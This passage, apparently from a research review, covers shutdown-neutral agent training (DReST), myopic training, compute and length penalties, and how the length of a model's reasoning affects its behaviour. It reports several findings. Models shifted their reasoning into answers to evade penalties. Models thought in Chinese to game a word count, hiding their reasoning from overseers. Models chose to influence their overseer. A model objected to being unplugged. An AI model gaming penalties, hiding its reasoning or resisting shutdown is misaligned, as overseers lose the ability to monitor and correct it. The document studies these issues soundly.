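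A company that regularly retrains its recommendation system on how many users are still active months later is doing something similar, though with far less complete data. The same thing would happen with MONA if the overseer based each round of approval on how well the latest agent's actions had turned out. Carroll and colleagues warn that it's often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic. A tester would have to look at the whole process that produced a system, including how its developers chose which version to keep, to find out how far ahead it has learned to plan.

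### Agents that don't mind how long they run

The shutdown theorem about patience assumed that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping this assumption instead of shortening the horizon. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, a laundry robot would rather fold ten shirts in ten minutes than eight in the same time. But it would have no preference between folding ten shirts in ten minutes and fifteen in twenty, and would choose between them at random.

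This differs from ordinary indifference. If the robot were exactly indifferent between the two, adding one shirt to the longer run would make it prefer that run, but here it still has no preference. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it couldn't change the probability that its run lasts any particular length of time. It would then have no reason to give anything up to delay or cause a shutdown, but it could still plan for all the time it might have.

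To train agents this way, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward called DReST and tested it on simple agents. An agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It goes through the same grid many times, and its reward for each run is

(c/m) × λˣ, where x = n − (i − 1)/k.

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The second factor depends on the agent's earlier runs: i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The more often the agent has chosen a length, the less it earns by choosing it again.

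Suppose there are two possible lengths and λ is 0.8. If the agent chose the short run first, another short run would earn 0.89 times the usual reward and a long one would earn 1.12 times. Over 32 runs, an agent that collects every coin it can earns about 9 points if it always chooses the same length, and averages about 35 if it chooses at random with equal odds. It can't deliberately alternate between lengths, because every run looks the same to it.

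The researchers use two measures. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. If pₗ is the probability of a run of length l, neutrality is

−Σ pₗ log₂ pₗ

which, with two possible lengths, is 1 for even odds and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that it collects, given the length it has chosen, averaged over its choices.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with DReST, using two standard learning algorithms and five training runs for each, and tested them on new grids. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 on neutrality and between 0.63 and 0.67 on usefulness. DReST agents scored between 0.74 and 0.77 on neutrality, which is what odds of roughly 4 to 1 would give, and 0.74 on usefulness. The researchers had not expected usefulness to rise. The ordinary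 agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorizing those grids.

### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice questions about the same kind of grid. With an ordinary reward, the model always chose the option with the most valuable coin, which required pressing the button. With DReST, it chose the best short run in 564 of 1,000 test questions and the best long run in the other 436.

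They then gave the models 100 questions in which influencing a human overseer would raise their expected reward but reduce human oversight. The model with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91 percent of the time, and the DReST model 47 percent. This large drop isn't clear evidence of neutrality about shutdown, because a model that had only learned to choose at random between two attractive options would also choose influence about half the time.

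The same group later addressed this problem by training two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and testing whether they would accept a worse result for every possible run length to make a longer run more likely. Qwen's average probability of accepting this trade fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 after, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Choosing at random would have moved both numbers toward 0.5.

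On control questions, Qwen was willing to influence the shutdown when doing so improved the result for each run length, as the theory predicts. Llama was reluctant even then, so it may have learned a cruder rule against affecting shutdown at all. That rule might be safe in many situations, but it isn't the one the theorem describes. Both models were tested only with questions about a shutdown, not with an actual one.

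### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutral agents do worse work and that the researchers' measure of usefulness doesn't show this. Suppose a short run offers coins worth 2 and a long run offers coins worth 4. An agent that always takes the long run collects 4, while a neutral agent averages 3, yet both get a perfect score for usefulness. If the long run offered 100, the neutral agent would average 51 instead of 100.

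Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who decides not to pay taxes because they would rather keep the money whether or not they go to jail. The mistake is to ignore that paying affects whether they go to jail. Likewise, a neutral agent does the best it can for each length of run but ignores that it could make the run longer.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, but argue that an agent that treats the length of its run as beyond its control can still work hard in whatever time it gets, as people do when someone else sets the closing time. They haven't yet tested this. The argument is convincing for jobs in which people decide when the system stops, but weaker when keeping itself running is part of the job. For example, if a flat battery counts as the end of a run, a neutral laundry robot won't leave even one shirt undone to recharge.

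A neutral robot would still build a helper if doing so would get more shirts folded no matter how long the run lasts. An exact copy of the robot would also be neutral, but another kind of helper might not be.

### From small tasks to working agents

The theorem behind MONA applies to tasks of any length, so the experiments are useful mainly for checking that training follows the incentives the theorem describes. They check this on two-step tasks with a language model and on tasks of up to fifty steps with a very simple agent. The researchers used a grid for the longer tasks because tasks of that length were impractical with language models.

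A software agent that works for a day may take hundreds of steps. An overseer can judge fairly easily whether a test is correct, but at step 40 of 400 they might have to predict whether rewriting a database will be worthwhile. The agent will do poor work if the overseer judges badly, but if developers let results guide the approval, they risk bringing back the cheating. The experiments don't show how much performance a developer would lose on such a task, and whether anyone uses the method probably depends on that loss.

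Frontier models also differ from these agents before training starts. The agent in Camera Dropbox has only the goals it learns on the grid, and it can't know that it is in training. A frontier model may know that it is in training, and it may already have a beyond-episode goal. MONA wouldn't reward it for pursuing that goal, but the model could still earn approval at every step and keep the goal.

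Another difficulty with DReST is deciding what counts as a run. Thornley thinks neutrality is easier to train reliably than good values because a trainer can easily see how long a run lasted. That is true on a grid with one agent and one button, but a company may run thousands of copies of a language model at once, pause some overnight and restart others from saved notes. Before rewarding the model for being neutral about when a run ends, the company would have to decide whether a pause, a restart or the loss of one copy counts as an ending.

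## Training experiments that charge for thinking

A penalty on computation changes how much a model thinks before it acts, whereas MONA changes how far ahead training counts the model's rewards. Researchers have run many experiments with such penalties, most of them to save the time and money that long thinking takes. They considered safety mainly when they asked whether people could still follow the shortened thinking.

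### When more thinking is worth its price

The theory behind these penalties first described people. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time and memory settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. He called this bounded rationality. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) describes a later version by Lieder and Griffiths, in which a reasoner maximizes the expected value of its decision minus a penalty for the computation it uses.

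Such a reasoner keeps computing only while the expected gain exceeds the penalty for the extra tokens. With the earlier scoring of 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.0001 points per token, another 1,000 tokens must raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose a model that answers at once is right half the time, and that successive blocks of 1,000 tokens would raise this to 70, 82, 89 and 93 percent. The first two blocks add 20 and 12 percentage points, so they are worth using. The third adds only 7, so the model should answer after 2,000 tokens even though more thinking would make it more accurate.

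The calculation is harder when progress comes in jumps. If the first block adds 2 points and the second adds 30, a model that considers one block at a time will stop immediately, although the two together add 32 points and carry a penalty equivalent to 20. The model also has to guess these numbers from experience with similar problems.

A learner tends to think for as long as it can when there is no penalty for doing so. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, trained a simple agent on tasks with deadlines and let it choose among five levels of deliberation, with higher levels being slower but more accurate. An agent trained as if thinking took no time chose the slowest level in 94 percent of tests and missed the deadline in 79 percent. An agent trained with thinking time counted chose the slowest level in 21 percent of tests and never missed a deadline. It succeeded in 47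 percent of tests, compared with 16 percent for the other agent.

A model can save effort even when its reward doesn't penalize thinking. Hu and colleagues gave language models puzzles in which two of several variables determined an outcome. The models mostly tested every pair when there were few variables, and shifted toward ruling out many pairs at once when there were more, although the researchers had not rewarded them for saving effort. So a model that adjusts its thinking to the problem may not have a compute penalty in its objective.

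### Fixed prices and discounts

The simplest method is a fixed length penalty, which subtracts c from the reward for each token in a response. A correct answer of L tokens then scores 1 − cL, and a wrong one scores −cL. If c is 0.0001, a correct answer that takes 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, which is worse than a wrong answer given immediately, so the model learns to give up on hard problems. *CARE-PO* (2026), which penalizes agents for calls to outside tools, avoids this problem by multiplying the value of the finished task by an efficiency factor, so that a failed attempt always scores below a successful one.

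Another solution is to charge only for correct answers. In the version that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a correct answer earns 1 − cL and a wrong one earns 0. If p is the chance of being right, the expected reward is

p(1 − cL)

and the rule for when to stop changes. Suppose a model has used 1,000 tokens at the same price and is considering 1,000 more. Its reward for a correct answer would fall from 0.9 to 0.8, so the extra thinking is worthwhile if it multiplies p by more than 1.125. A model with an 80 percent chance of success still has to gain 10 percentage points, but one with a 20 percent chance has to gain only 2.5. On a problem it is certain to fail, thinking costs it nothing.

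*Think Dense, Not Long* warns that combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often makes models perform worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. *FrogNano* (2026) lets a small coding agent use N tokens without penalty, then penalizes longer successful runs by α ln(n/N), where n is the number of tokens used and α sets the strength. Each doubling beyond N therefore adds the same penalty. *ERR+* (2026) compares each response with others to the same problem, so the model isn't penalized just because a problem requires a long answer. However, this kind of comparison keeps favoring shorter answers. Once a model has learned to answer in about 100 tokens, a correct answer of 95 tokens still scores higher than one of 105.

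Trainers can also discount the reward for each token, so that a correct answer after L thinking tokens earns γᴸ. With γ at 0.9999, another 1,000 tokens shrink the reward to about 90.5 percent of what it was. They are worthwhile if they raise the chance of success from 50 percent to more than about 55.3 percent. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove that mild enough discounting need not reduce accuracy. If ε stands for 1 − γ and is very small, the expected reward is approximately

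p[1 − ε(L − 1)]

where L is now the average length of a successful attempt. As ε shrinks, any difference in p outweighs any difference in L, so length only breaks ties. The best policy then has the highest accuracy available and, among policies that accurate, the shortest successful attempts. In their experiments on mathematics, Ayoub and colleagues obtained much shorter responses with about the same accuracy.

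Some tasks need a milder discount than others. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete requests in simulated apps and tried a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, which reduces a reward to about 36 percent of its value over 20 turns. Compared with no discounting, success rates fell by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points in models of increasing size. The losses were mostly on medium and hard tasks, because the discount discouraged steps that those tasks required.

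A discount can also control a model from outside. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, trained a small program to read an agent's thinking and decide when to cut it off. On simulated shopping tasks, one setting reduced thinking by 42 percent, and the success rate was 42.8 percent instead of 43.0. The reasoning model received no new training, so its objective did not change.

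### Targets and budgets

A method called L1 puts a target length in the prompt, such as "Think for 3,000 tokens", and rewards the model for matching it:

1 − α|target − L| for a correct answer, and −α|target − L| for a wrong one.

The penalty applies whether the model uses fewer tokens than requested or more. If the model is asked to use 3,000 tokens and solves the problem in 1,000, it scores higher by spending another 2,000 before it answers. L1 therefore teaches a model to follow an instruction about length, which is useful to a person who wants to control cost, but it doesn't teach the model to save compute.

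*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a deadline measured in actual time. A late answer earned nothing. A correct answer on time earned a bonus that rose with the share of the time used, so the reward encouraged the model to use more time before the deadline. The trained model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), finished 53 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems within a tight limit. Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size without this training, finished 30 percent.

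If a model only has to stay within a budget, a trainer can reward it only for correct answers that do so. Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics problems, each with a stated budget of between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. They also trained a copy with the same 8,000-token limit but rewarded it only for being correct. With a stated budget of 1,000 tokens, this copy was correct 78.6% of the time when allowed to run over, but gave a correct answer within the budget only 28.4% of the time. The model rewarded for staying within the budget did so with a correct answer 73.3% of the time.

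The budget-trained model lost little accuracy. It was right 76.5% of the time when the testers ignored the limit, and it used an average of 421 tokens, while the model trained only for correctness used 1,892. When the stated budget rose to 8,000 tokens, the budget-trained model used 1,409. Another copy, trained only for correctness with a limit of 16,000 tokens, succeeded within the 1,000-token budget 3.7% of the time. Comparing the two correctness-only models shows that a tighter external cutoff during training shortens a model's thinking, but much less than a reward that depends on the budget.

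### Eleven objectives for agents

An agent that works over many turns has to divide its budget among them. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, October 2026) compares eleven training objectives for such agents. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out a user's requests in simulated apps. The budget limited tokens, turns or calls to the apps' functions, and at every turn the agent could see how much remained.

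The objectives differ mainly in how they treat going over budget. Gate gives a reward of 1 for success within the budget and 0 otherwise. Gate-Neg also subtracts 1 for any overrun. Sigmoid-Gate subtracts a penalty that starts at the budget and grows toward 1. Linear-Cost applies a penalty from the first action. Dual combines a penalty for the size of the overrun with a penalty for any overrun at all. The second penalty rises during training if the agent goes over budget too often.

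The table shows the rewards for a run that uses half its budget and one that exceeds its budget by 50 percent. The last column shows how many percentage points, on average, each objective's rate of success within budget fell below the best rate any objective achieved at the same budget.

| Objective | Success, half the budget | Success, 50% over | Failure, half the budget | Failure, 50% over | Average gap to best |
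|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Dual | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.92 |

Dual came closest to the best result on average, while Sigmoid-Gate was most often the best at an individual budget. When nothing stopped agents from going over budget, those trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within it most reliably, but they completed fewer tasks. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the heavy penalty made them hesitant near the limit. Gate-Neg gives a higher reward for failing within budget than for succeeding slightly over it, which a designer would want only if overspending is worse than failure.

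Before this training, agents usually failed to complete tasks within budget, even when told what the budget was. With 36 turns, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 37 percent of the time and the smaller model 19 percent. Agents trained with the stronger objectives also adapted to budgets they had never seen and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

The Trunc and Gate objectives both rewarded only success within budget, but under Trunc the trainers used an external cutoff to stop every run at its budget, while Gate set the limit only through the reward. Trunc's average gap was 7.56 points, more than twice Gate's. Under Gate, the agent could exceed its budget, finish the task and receive no reward, so training could discourage the actions that took it over budget. Lamb and colleagues point out that staying within budget under Trunc doesn't show that the agent has learned to stop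 by itself.

None of the objectives produced perfect compliance, and Lamb and colleagues say that a strict budget still requires a cutoff. They tested two sizes of one model family, mostly with one training run per objective, so the exact ranking could easily change.

### Ways around the charge

When a penalty applies to only part of a model's output, the model can move its thinking to the rest. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) trains hybrid models, which can write out their thinking first or answer directly. Some responses skipped the thinking section but were too long for direct answers, apparently because the model did its thinking inside the answer. The paper treats this as reward hacking and gives such a response −2 points, whether or not it is correct. Ayoub and colleagues discount only thinking tokens, so a model trained with their design could also move its thinking into the answer.

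A length penalty can also prevent reward hacking. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), when a model was trained without a penalty, its thinking stayed roughly the same length while its answers grew rapidly, because longer answers tended to score better. With a penalty, thinking and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter than without it.

Models can also answer too early. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) added a length penalty to the training of a search agent. The average number of turns fell from 5.41 to 4.66, and success fell from 29.50 to 22.58 percent. The penalty shortened responses to both easy and hard questions. Another method in the paper cut as many tokens from responses to easy questions but made responses to hard ones slightly longer than before training, and success rose to 30.72 percent. Much of the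 loss under the penalty therefore seems to have come from cutting work that the hard questions needed. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) guards against the most blatant form of this problem by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct.

The unit the trainer counts also matters. When Lamb and colleagues limited turns, their agents put more function calls into each turn. One trained with Sigmoid-Gate averaged 1.87 calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns and 1.53 with a budget of 32, while an agent trained only for success averaged about one. This was not cheating, because the prompt had advised agents to combine calls, but it meant that the limit on turns only partly limited what the agents did in the apps.

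*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest case of budget gaming, which comes from earlier work by MacDermott and colleagues. The trainers penalized models for the number of words in their thinking, and the models learned to think in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces would count very few. The models reduced the penalty without necessarily thinking less, and an overseer who couldn't read Chinese could no longer follow their thinking.

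### What a monitor can still read

Rewarding a model for writing less of its thinking could make it harder for people to oversee the model by reading that thinking. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this concern by training three models, with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. To shorten the thinking, they used a hard cutoff, L1, and a bonus for responses that were shorter than others to the same problem. They then asked two questions about the shortened thinking.

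The first measure was whether the thinking helped another model predict how the trained model would answer similar questions. In 11 of 15 settings, it became significantly less helpful. On one model, L1 shortened the thinking by about 70 percent and roughly halved this measure. But most of the decline came from the models answering less consistently, which no written explanation could make up for. For instance, one model originally said that every patient with a diabetic glucose level had diabetes, and its thinking gave glucose as the reason. After training, its thinking still emphasized glucose, but its answers no longer followed glucose as reliably. One model's thinking, however, became 65 percent shorter and slightly more useful for prediction.

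The second question was whether a monitor could tell from the thinking that something improper had influenced an answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues scored the monitor from 0 to 1, combining how often it caught real influence with how often it avoided false alarms. When the influence was a user's political or personal views, the score never fell by more than 0.08, even with thinking up to 70 percent shorter, since a model needs only a sentence to mention whom it is trying to please.

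Results were worse on medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that most colleagues favored a particular wrong answer. With L1's smallest target, 512 tokens, the score fell by more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 on one. In one model that had followed the hint, the monitor judged that the thinking did not mention the hint in 40 percent of cases, up from 6 percent before training. Another model more often presented the hint as agreeing with a medical argument, which made the hint look harmless.

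The size of the drop depended more on how much training had shortened a model's thinking than on how long the thinking ended up. One model lost a larger share of its thinking than another but still wrote more, and it scored 0.49 against the other's 0.83. So a developer can't set one safe minimum length for every model. Longer thinking isn't always easier to monitor, either. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that giving a small model room for longer responses in training made it harder to monitor in most subjects.

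These tests cover only hints that researchers planted in a prompt, not agents on long tasks or models with something to hide. In another study that Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite, Max Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would make thinking harder to monitor, and confirmed this in toy tasks. So far, it still seems possible to catch simple outside influences after moderate shortening, but heavy shortening is a risk.

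### Brief thinking about distant outcomes

Penalizing an agent for each token it uses doesn't shorten its horizon, because a plan with distant results may need little computing. The rewards in these experiments don't shorten it either, because Lamb and colleagues used no discounting, and Ayoub and colleagues discounted rewards according to how much a model thinks before answering, not by how long the results take to arrive.

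Suppose the laundry robot's goal is to maximize its score over all time, where each folded shirt adds one point and each token of thinking subtracts a fixed penalty. Planning today's load takes 300 tokens and gets 10 shirts folded. Planning a second robot takes 2,000 tokens and will eventually get 10,000 shirts folded. The robot will plan today's load only if the penalty is less than about 0.033 points per token, but it will plan the second robot at any penalty below 5 points. A designer who raised the penalty to discourage the long-term plan would stop the ordinary laundry first.

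A charge does discourage speculative searches for ways to gain power. If the 2,000 tokens had only a one in a million chance of producing a workable plan for the second robot, they would be worth 0.01 points on average, while the usual charge of 0.0001 points per token would deduct 0.2. But a robot doesn't need much thought to see that it can't fold shirts with the power off.

Penalizing tokens during training might also make long-term goals less likely to develop. If a scheming model writes 50 tokens before every answer about how getting reward now serves its long-term goal, it loses 0.005 points each time, and training would favor a model that skips this reasoning. However, the model could stop writing the reasoning down and keep the goal. On the medical questions, shortened thinking sometimes left out a hint that still changed the answer, so a model's written thinking can omit something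 that influences its behavior.

None of these experiments measured long-horizon instrumental behavior. The researchers counted correct answers, tokens and completed tasks, and some tested how informative the thinking was. A model solving a mathematics problem has no off switch to disable and gains nothing by acquiring resources for later. A first test would need fairly little compute, because many of these models are small. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a length penalty and one without, and give both the questions that Cullen and colleagues used to test whether a model would influence its overseer for a higher reward. If training with the penalty only shortens the model's thinking, both copies should choose to influence the overseer about equally often.

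## Tests of reasoning models with more and less thinking

A tester can change how long a trained model thinks by changing one line in a request. Researchers have mostly used this to find out whether more thinking makes models more accurate, and less often whether it makes them behave worse. If models needed long thinking to work out how to cheat or protect themselves, shortening it would be an easy safeguard.

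### How testers change the amount of thinking

Many models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found that this setting works more like a multiplier on computation than a limit. On software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort, so the model spent more at the higher setting even on tasks it could solve at low effort. Testers can also use the prompt to request a specific number of tokens, but *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that models may not follow such requests precisely.

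A hard cap cuts the output off at a fixed length. Testers usually count an unfinished answer as wrong, so the score depends on how long-winded a model is as well as how well it reasons. In *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026), a cap of 1,024 tokens left between 78 and 100 percent of the unmodified models' responses unfinished. Raising the cap has little effect once a model has enough room to finish. In one test reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, 99.47 percent of answers were the same under caps of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens.

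Budget forcing, a method from *s1* (2025), lets the tester control when the model stops thinking. If the model tries to finish early, the tester adds the word "Wait" to keep it thinking. When the budget runs out, the tester inserts the marker that ends the thinking, and the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far. A hard cap, by contrast, can cut the model off before it answers.

The way a test forces the length of a model's thinking can change the result. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) had six small models choose bids in auctions where a calculator could find the best bid. With exactly 768 tokens of forced thinking, the models closed 42 to 85 percent of the gap between answering without thinking and using the calculator. Five of them closed at least 91 percent when they could stop on their own within 4,096 tokens. For the weakest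 model, ending the thinking section before asking for the answer raised the figure at 768 tokens from 42 to 84 percent, with the same thinking.

Testers can also compare a model's shorter and longer responses to the same question without controlling how long it thinks. This shows how the model normally behaves, but it may think longer because it is already confused, so a mistake after long thinking could come from the confusion rather than the length.

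These tests either cut off a model's thinking at a hard cap or ask it to keep to a stated length, so they can't show how a model with the goal of saving compute would behave.

### When more thinking stops helping

Overthinking means thinking longer than is useful for a task, which sometimes makes the result worse. Chen and colleagues drew attention to it in 2024 with sums as simple as 2 + 3. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the finding that, on simple arithmetic, reasoning models used far more tokens than ordinary language models and were barely more accurate.

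On harder problems, allowing too few tokens is a bigger danger. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, gave six models four sets of mathematics problems and up to 256,000 tokens for each answer. They then calculated what the scores would have been under lower caps by counting every response over the cap as wrong. The table shows the average accuracy of three of the models.

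| Model | Average tokens used | No effective cap | 32K cap | 16K cap | 8K cap | 2K cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 4,844 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 73.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 8,619 | 89.4% | 88.0% | 77.3% | 60.2% | 27.7% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 18,099 | 92.2% | 80.0% | 55.9% | 38.5% | 7.8% |

Qwen-3.6-Plus was the most accurate of the six models without a cap and the least accurate with a cap of 2,000 tokens. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, none of the models solved any problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Zeng and colleagues applied the caps after the models had generated their responses, so the models had no reason to be brief. The scores show how much a sudden cutoff would reduce accuracy, but they provide little evidence of how well these models could reason if they knew they had to be quick.

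A cap can cut a model off after it has done the reasoning but before it finishes giving the answer. In another test by Zeng and colleagues, a smaller model found the key step of an AIME problem within a few hundred tokens, then checked its work repeatedly. The answer was 117, and the model hit its cap of about 8,000 tokens just after writing "answer is 11". Forcing an answer avoids this. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that 256 thinking tokens were enough for a model to reach at least 95 percent of its usual accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier problems. By contrast, Qwen-3.6-Plus scored 18 percent on the same set with a cap of 2,000 tokens.

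In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced two older open models to think for between 500 and 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, the better model's accuracy rose from 28.2 percent to 55.8 percent at 12,000 tokens, then fell to 54.9 percent at 16,000. This drop is about half a problem, so it is better evidence that more thinking stops helping than that it does harm. They also report that after 12,000 tokens the model changed 79 right answers to wrong ones and only 24 wrong answers to right ones. That would be a net loss of 55 right answers, but the model had only about 33 right answers at 12,000 tokens, so these counts are inconsistent with the accuracy figures.

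The individual examples are more convincing. On one counting problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but changed it to 198 after reasoning that it might have overcounted.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the waste more systematically in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They took complete pieces of thinking from six models, cut each off at many points, and had the model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3 percent of the thinking came after the point where accuracy was highest, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

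Some of this gap is probably luck, because the researchers picked the peak in hindsight. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of being right wherever they cut off its thinking. With 16 answers at each of 30 points, accuracy at the best point will typically be about 75 percent, and thinking to the end will seem to have lowered it by 25 points. The finding that most later steps left accuracy unchanged is less open to this objection.

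### Dropping an idea too soon

Reasoning models can also abandon a promising line of thought too early, which researchers call underthinking. Unlike a model that stops prematurely, a model that underthinks may still use its whole budget, but on other ideas. In one problem that Zeng and colleagues describe, a model had to find every function that satisfied an equation. It kept substituting special values such as zero, never settled on an approach that would have solved the problem, and reached its limit at about 8,000 tokens.

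A larger budget gives a model more room to finish each idea, but also to abandon one that has already worked. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong. In about two-thirds, the model explicitly reconsidered the answer and rejected it. In another fifth, it tried a different method and made a mistake. For instance, it solved a number theory problem correctly, then started again with another theorem and got the arithmetic wrong.

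### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling. It didn't appear on standard arithmetic tests, so they built tasks to produce it. Their results show that the failure exists but don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

The researchers varied the length of the models' reasoning in two main ways. In the controlled tests, they used phrases such as "think harder" to tell the model how much to think, along with a token budget or, for OpenAI's models, an effort setting. Models thought longer when given a larger budget, but the relationship was loose. In the natural tests, they asked the model to work step by step, collected five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

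The first group of tasks hid a trivial question among distractions. A prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, add several sentences of irrelevant statistics or computer code, and then ask how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as it reasoned longer about prompts with statistics. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for its shortest responses to 30 percent for its longest. That drop appeared only in the natural tests, so confusion may have made some of the responses longer. The statistics had little effect on OpenAI's o3, and its accuracy improved with more reasoning in the controlled tests with code.

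Another version imitated famous puzzles. One prompt mentioned a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, but the question was how many rooms there were. Models tried to solve the birthday paradox, although the answer was one. More distractions tended to raise accuracy, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognize.

In the second kind of task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on them and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but were weaker predictors. Giving the models examples of real students with their grades largely fixed the problem.

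The third kind of test used logic puzzles in which a model has to work out who has which property from a list of clues. Results were mixed when the researchers set the reasoning budget, but when the models determined how long to reason, accuracy generally fell as responses got longer. In the shortest responses, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they tried every possible arrangement and kept rechecking deductions they had already made.

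### What a model says about being unplugged

Gema and colleagues also gave the models questions about AI safety. In one example, the model learns that its developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug it, and must say whether it is okay with that. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 percent. The share rose from 72 to 76 percent for o3 and stayed at about 71 or 72 percent for DeepSeek R1. Most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends.

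Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having a sense of self-preservation. With a large reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to lose its ability to interact and help people, while questioning whether this preference was real or simulated. Even at the shortest reasoning length, it objected to being turned off in about 40 percent of its answers.

These answers show what the model says when asked, but not that it would act to stay on, because nothing it wrote could affect whether anyone unplugged it. A longer response also leaves more room to imitate the many stories people have written about machines that fear being switched off. The model's reasons are still worth reading. If it wants to keep running so that it can help users, its reason is instrumental, and a task with an end date might remove it. If it wants to keep running for its own sake, the end date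 would make no difference.

### Steady aims and scattered errors

Several of the same researchers then asked whether mistakes after long reasoning look like pursuit of a wrong goal. In Hägele, Gema and colleagues' *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), they gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Suppose a laundry robot should fold 10 shirts a day, but folds 5 on half the days and 11 on the rest. Its average is 8, so its bias is 2, which is squared to give 4. Each day's result is 3 away from the average, so the variance is 9. The total error is 4 plus 9, or 13, and about 69 percent of it comes from variance. The researchers call this share error-incoherence. A robot that folded 8 shirts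 every day would have an error-incoherence of zero.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, using a version of the formula suited to each. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning and on programming tasks that took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers also compared responses to the same question. The longer half of these responses was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were substantially more incoherent.

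Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so the earlier result doesn't mean that letting a model think more makes it more erratic. The researchers suggest that a larger budget helps models go back and correct mistakes, though developers haven't published how these budgets work.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because most of their tasks had a known right answer and they believe none of the tasks seriously misdescribed what people wanted. They worry that bias would come to dominate in capable models whose training objective was wrong.

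Varied results can also come from a fixed goal. Suppose a robot wanted to keep its owner away from the off switch. It might fold too few shirts one day and too many the next, depending on where the owner was standing, and a tester who only counted shirts would call it incoherent.

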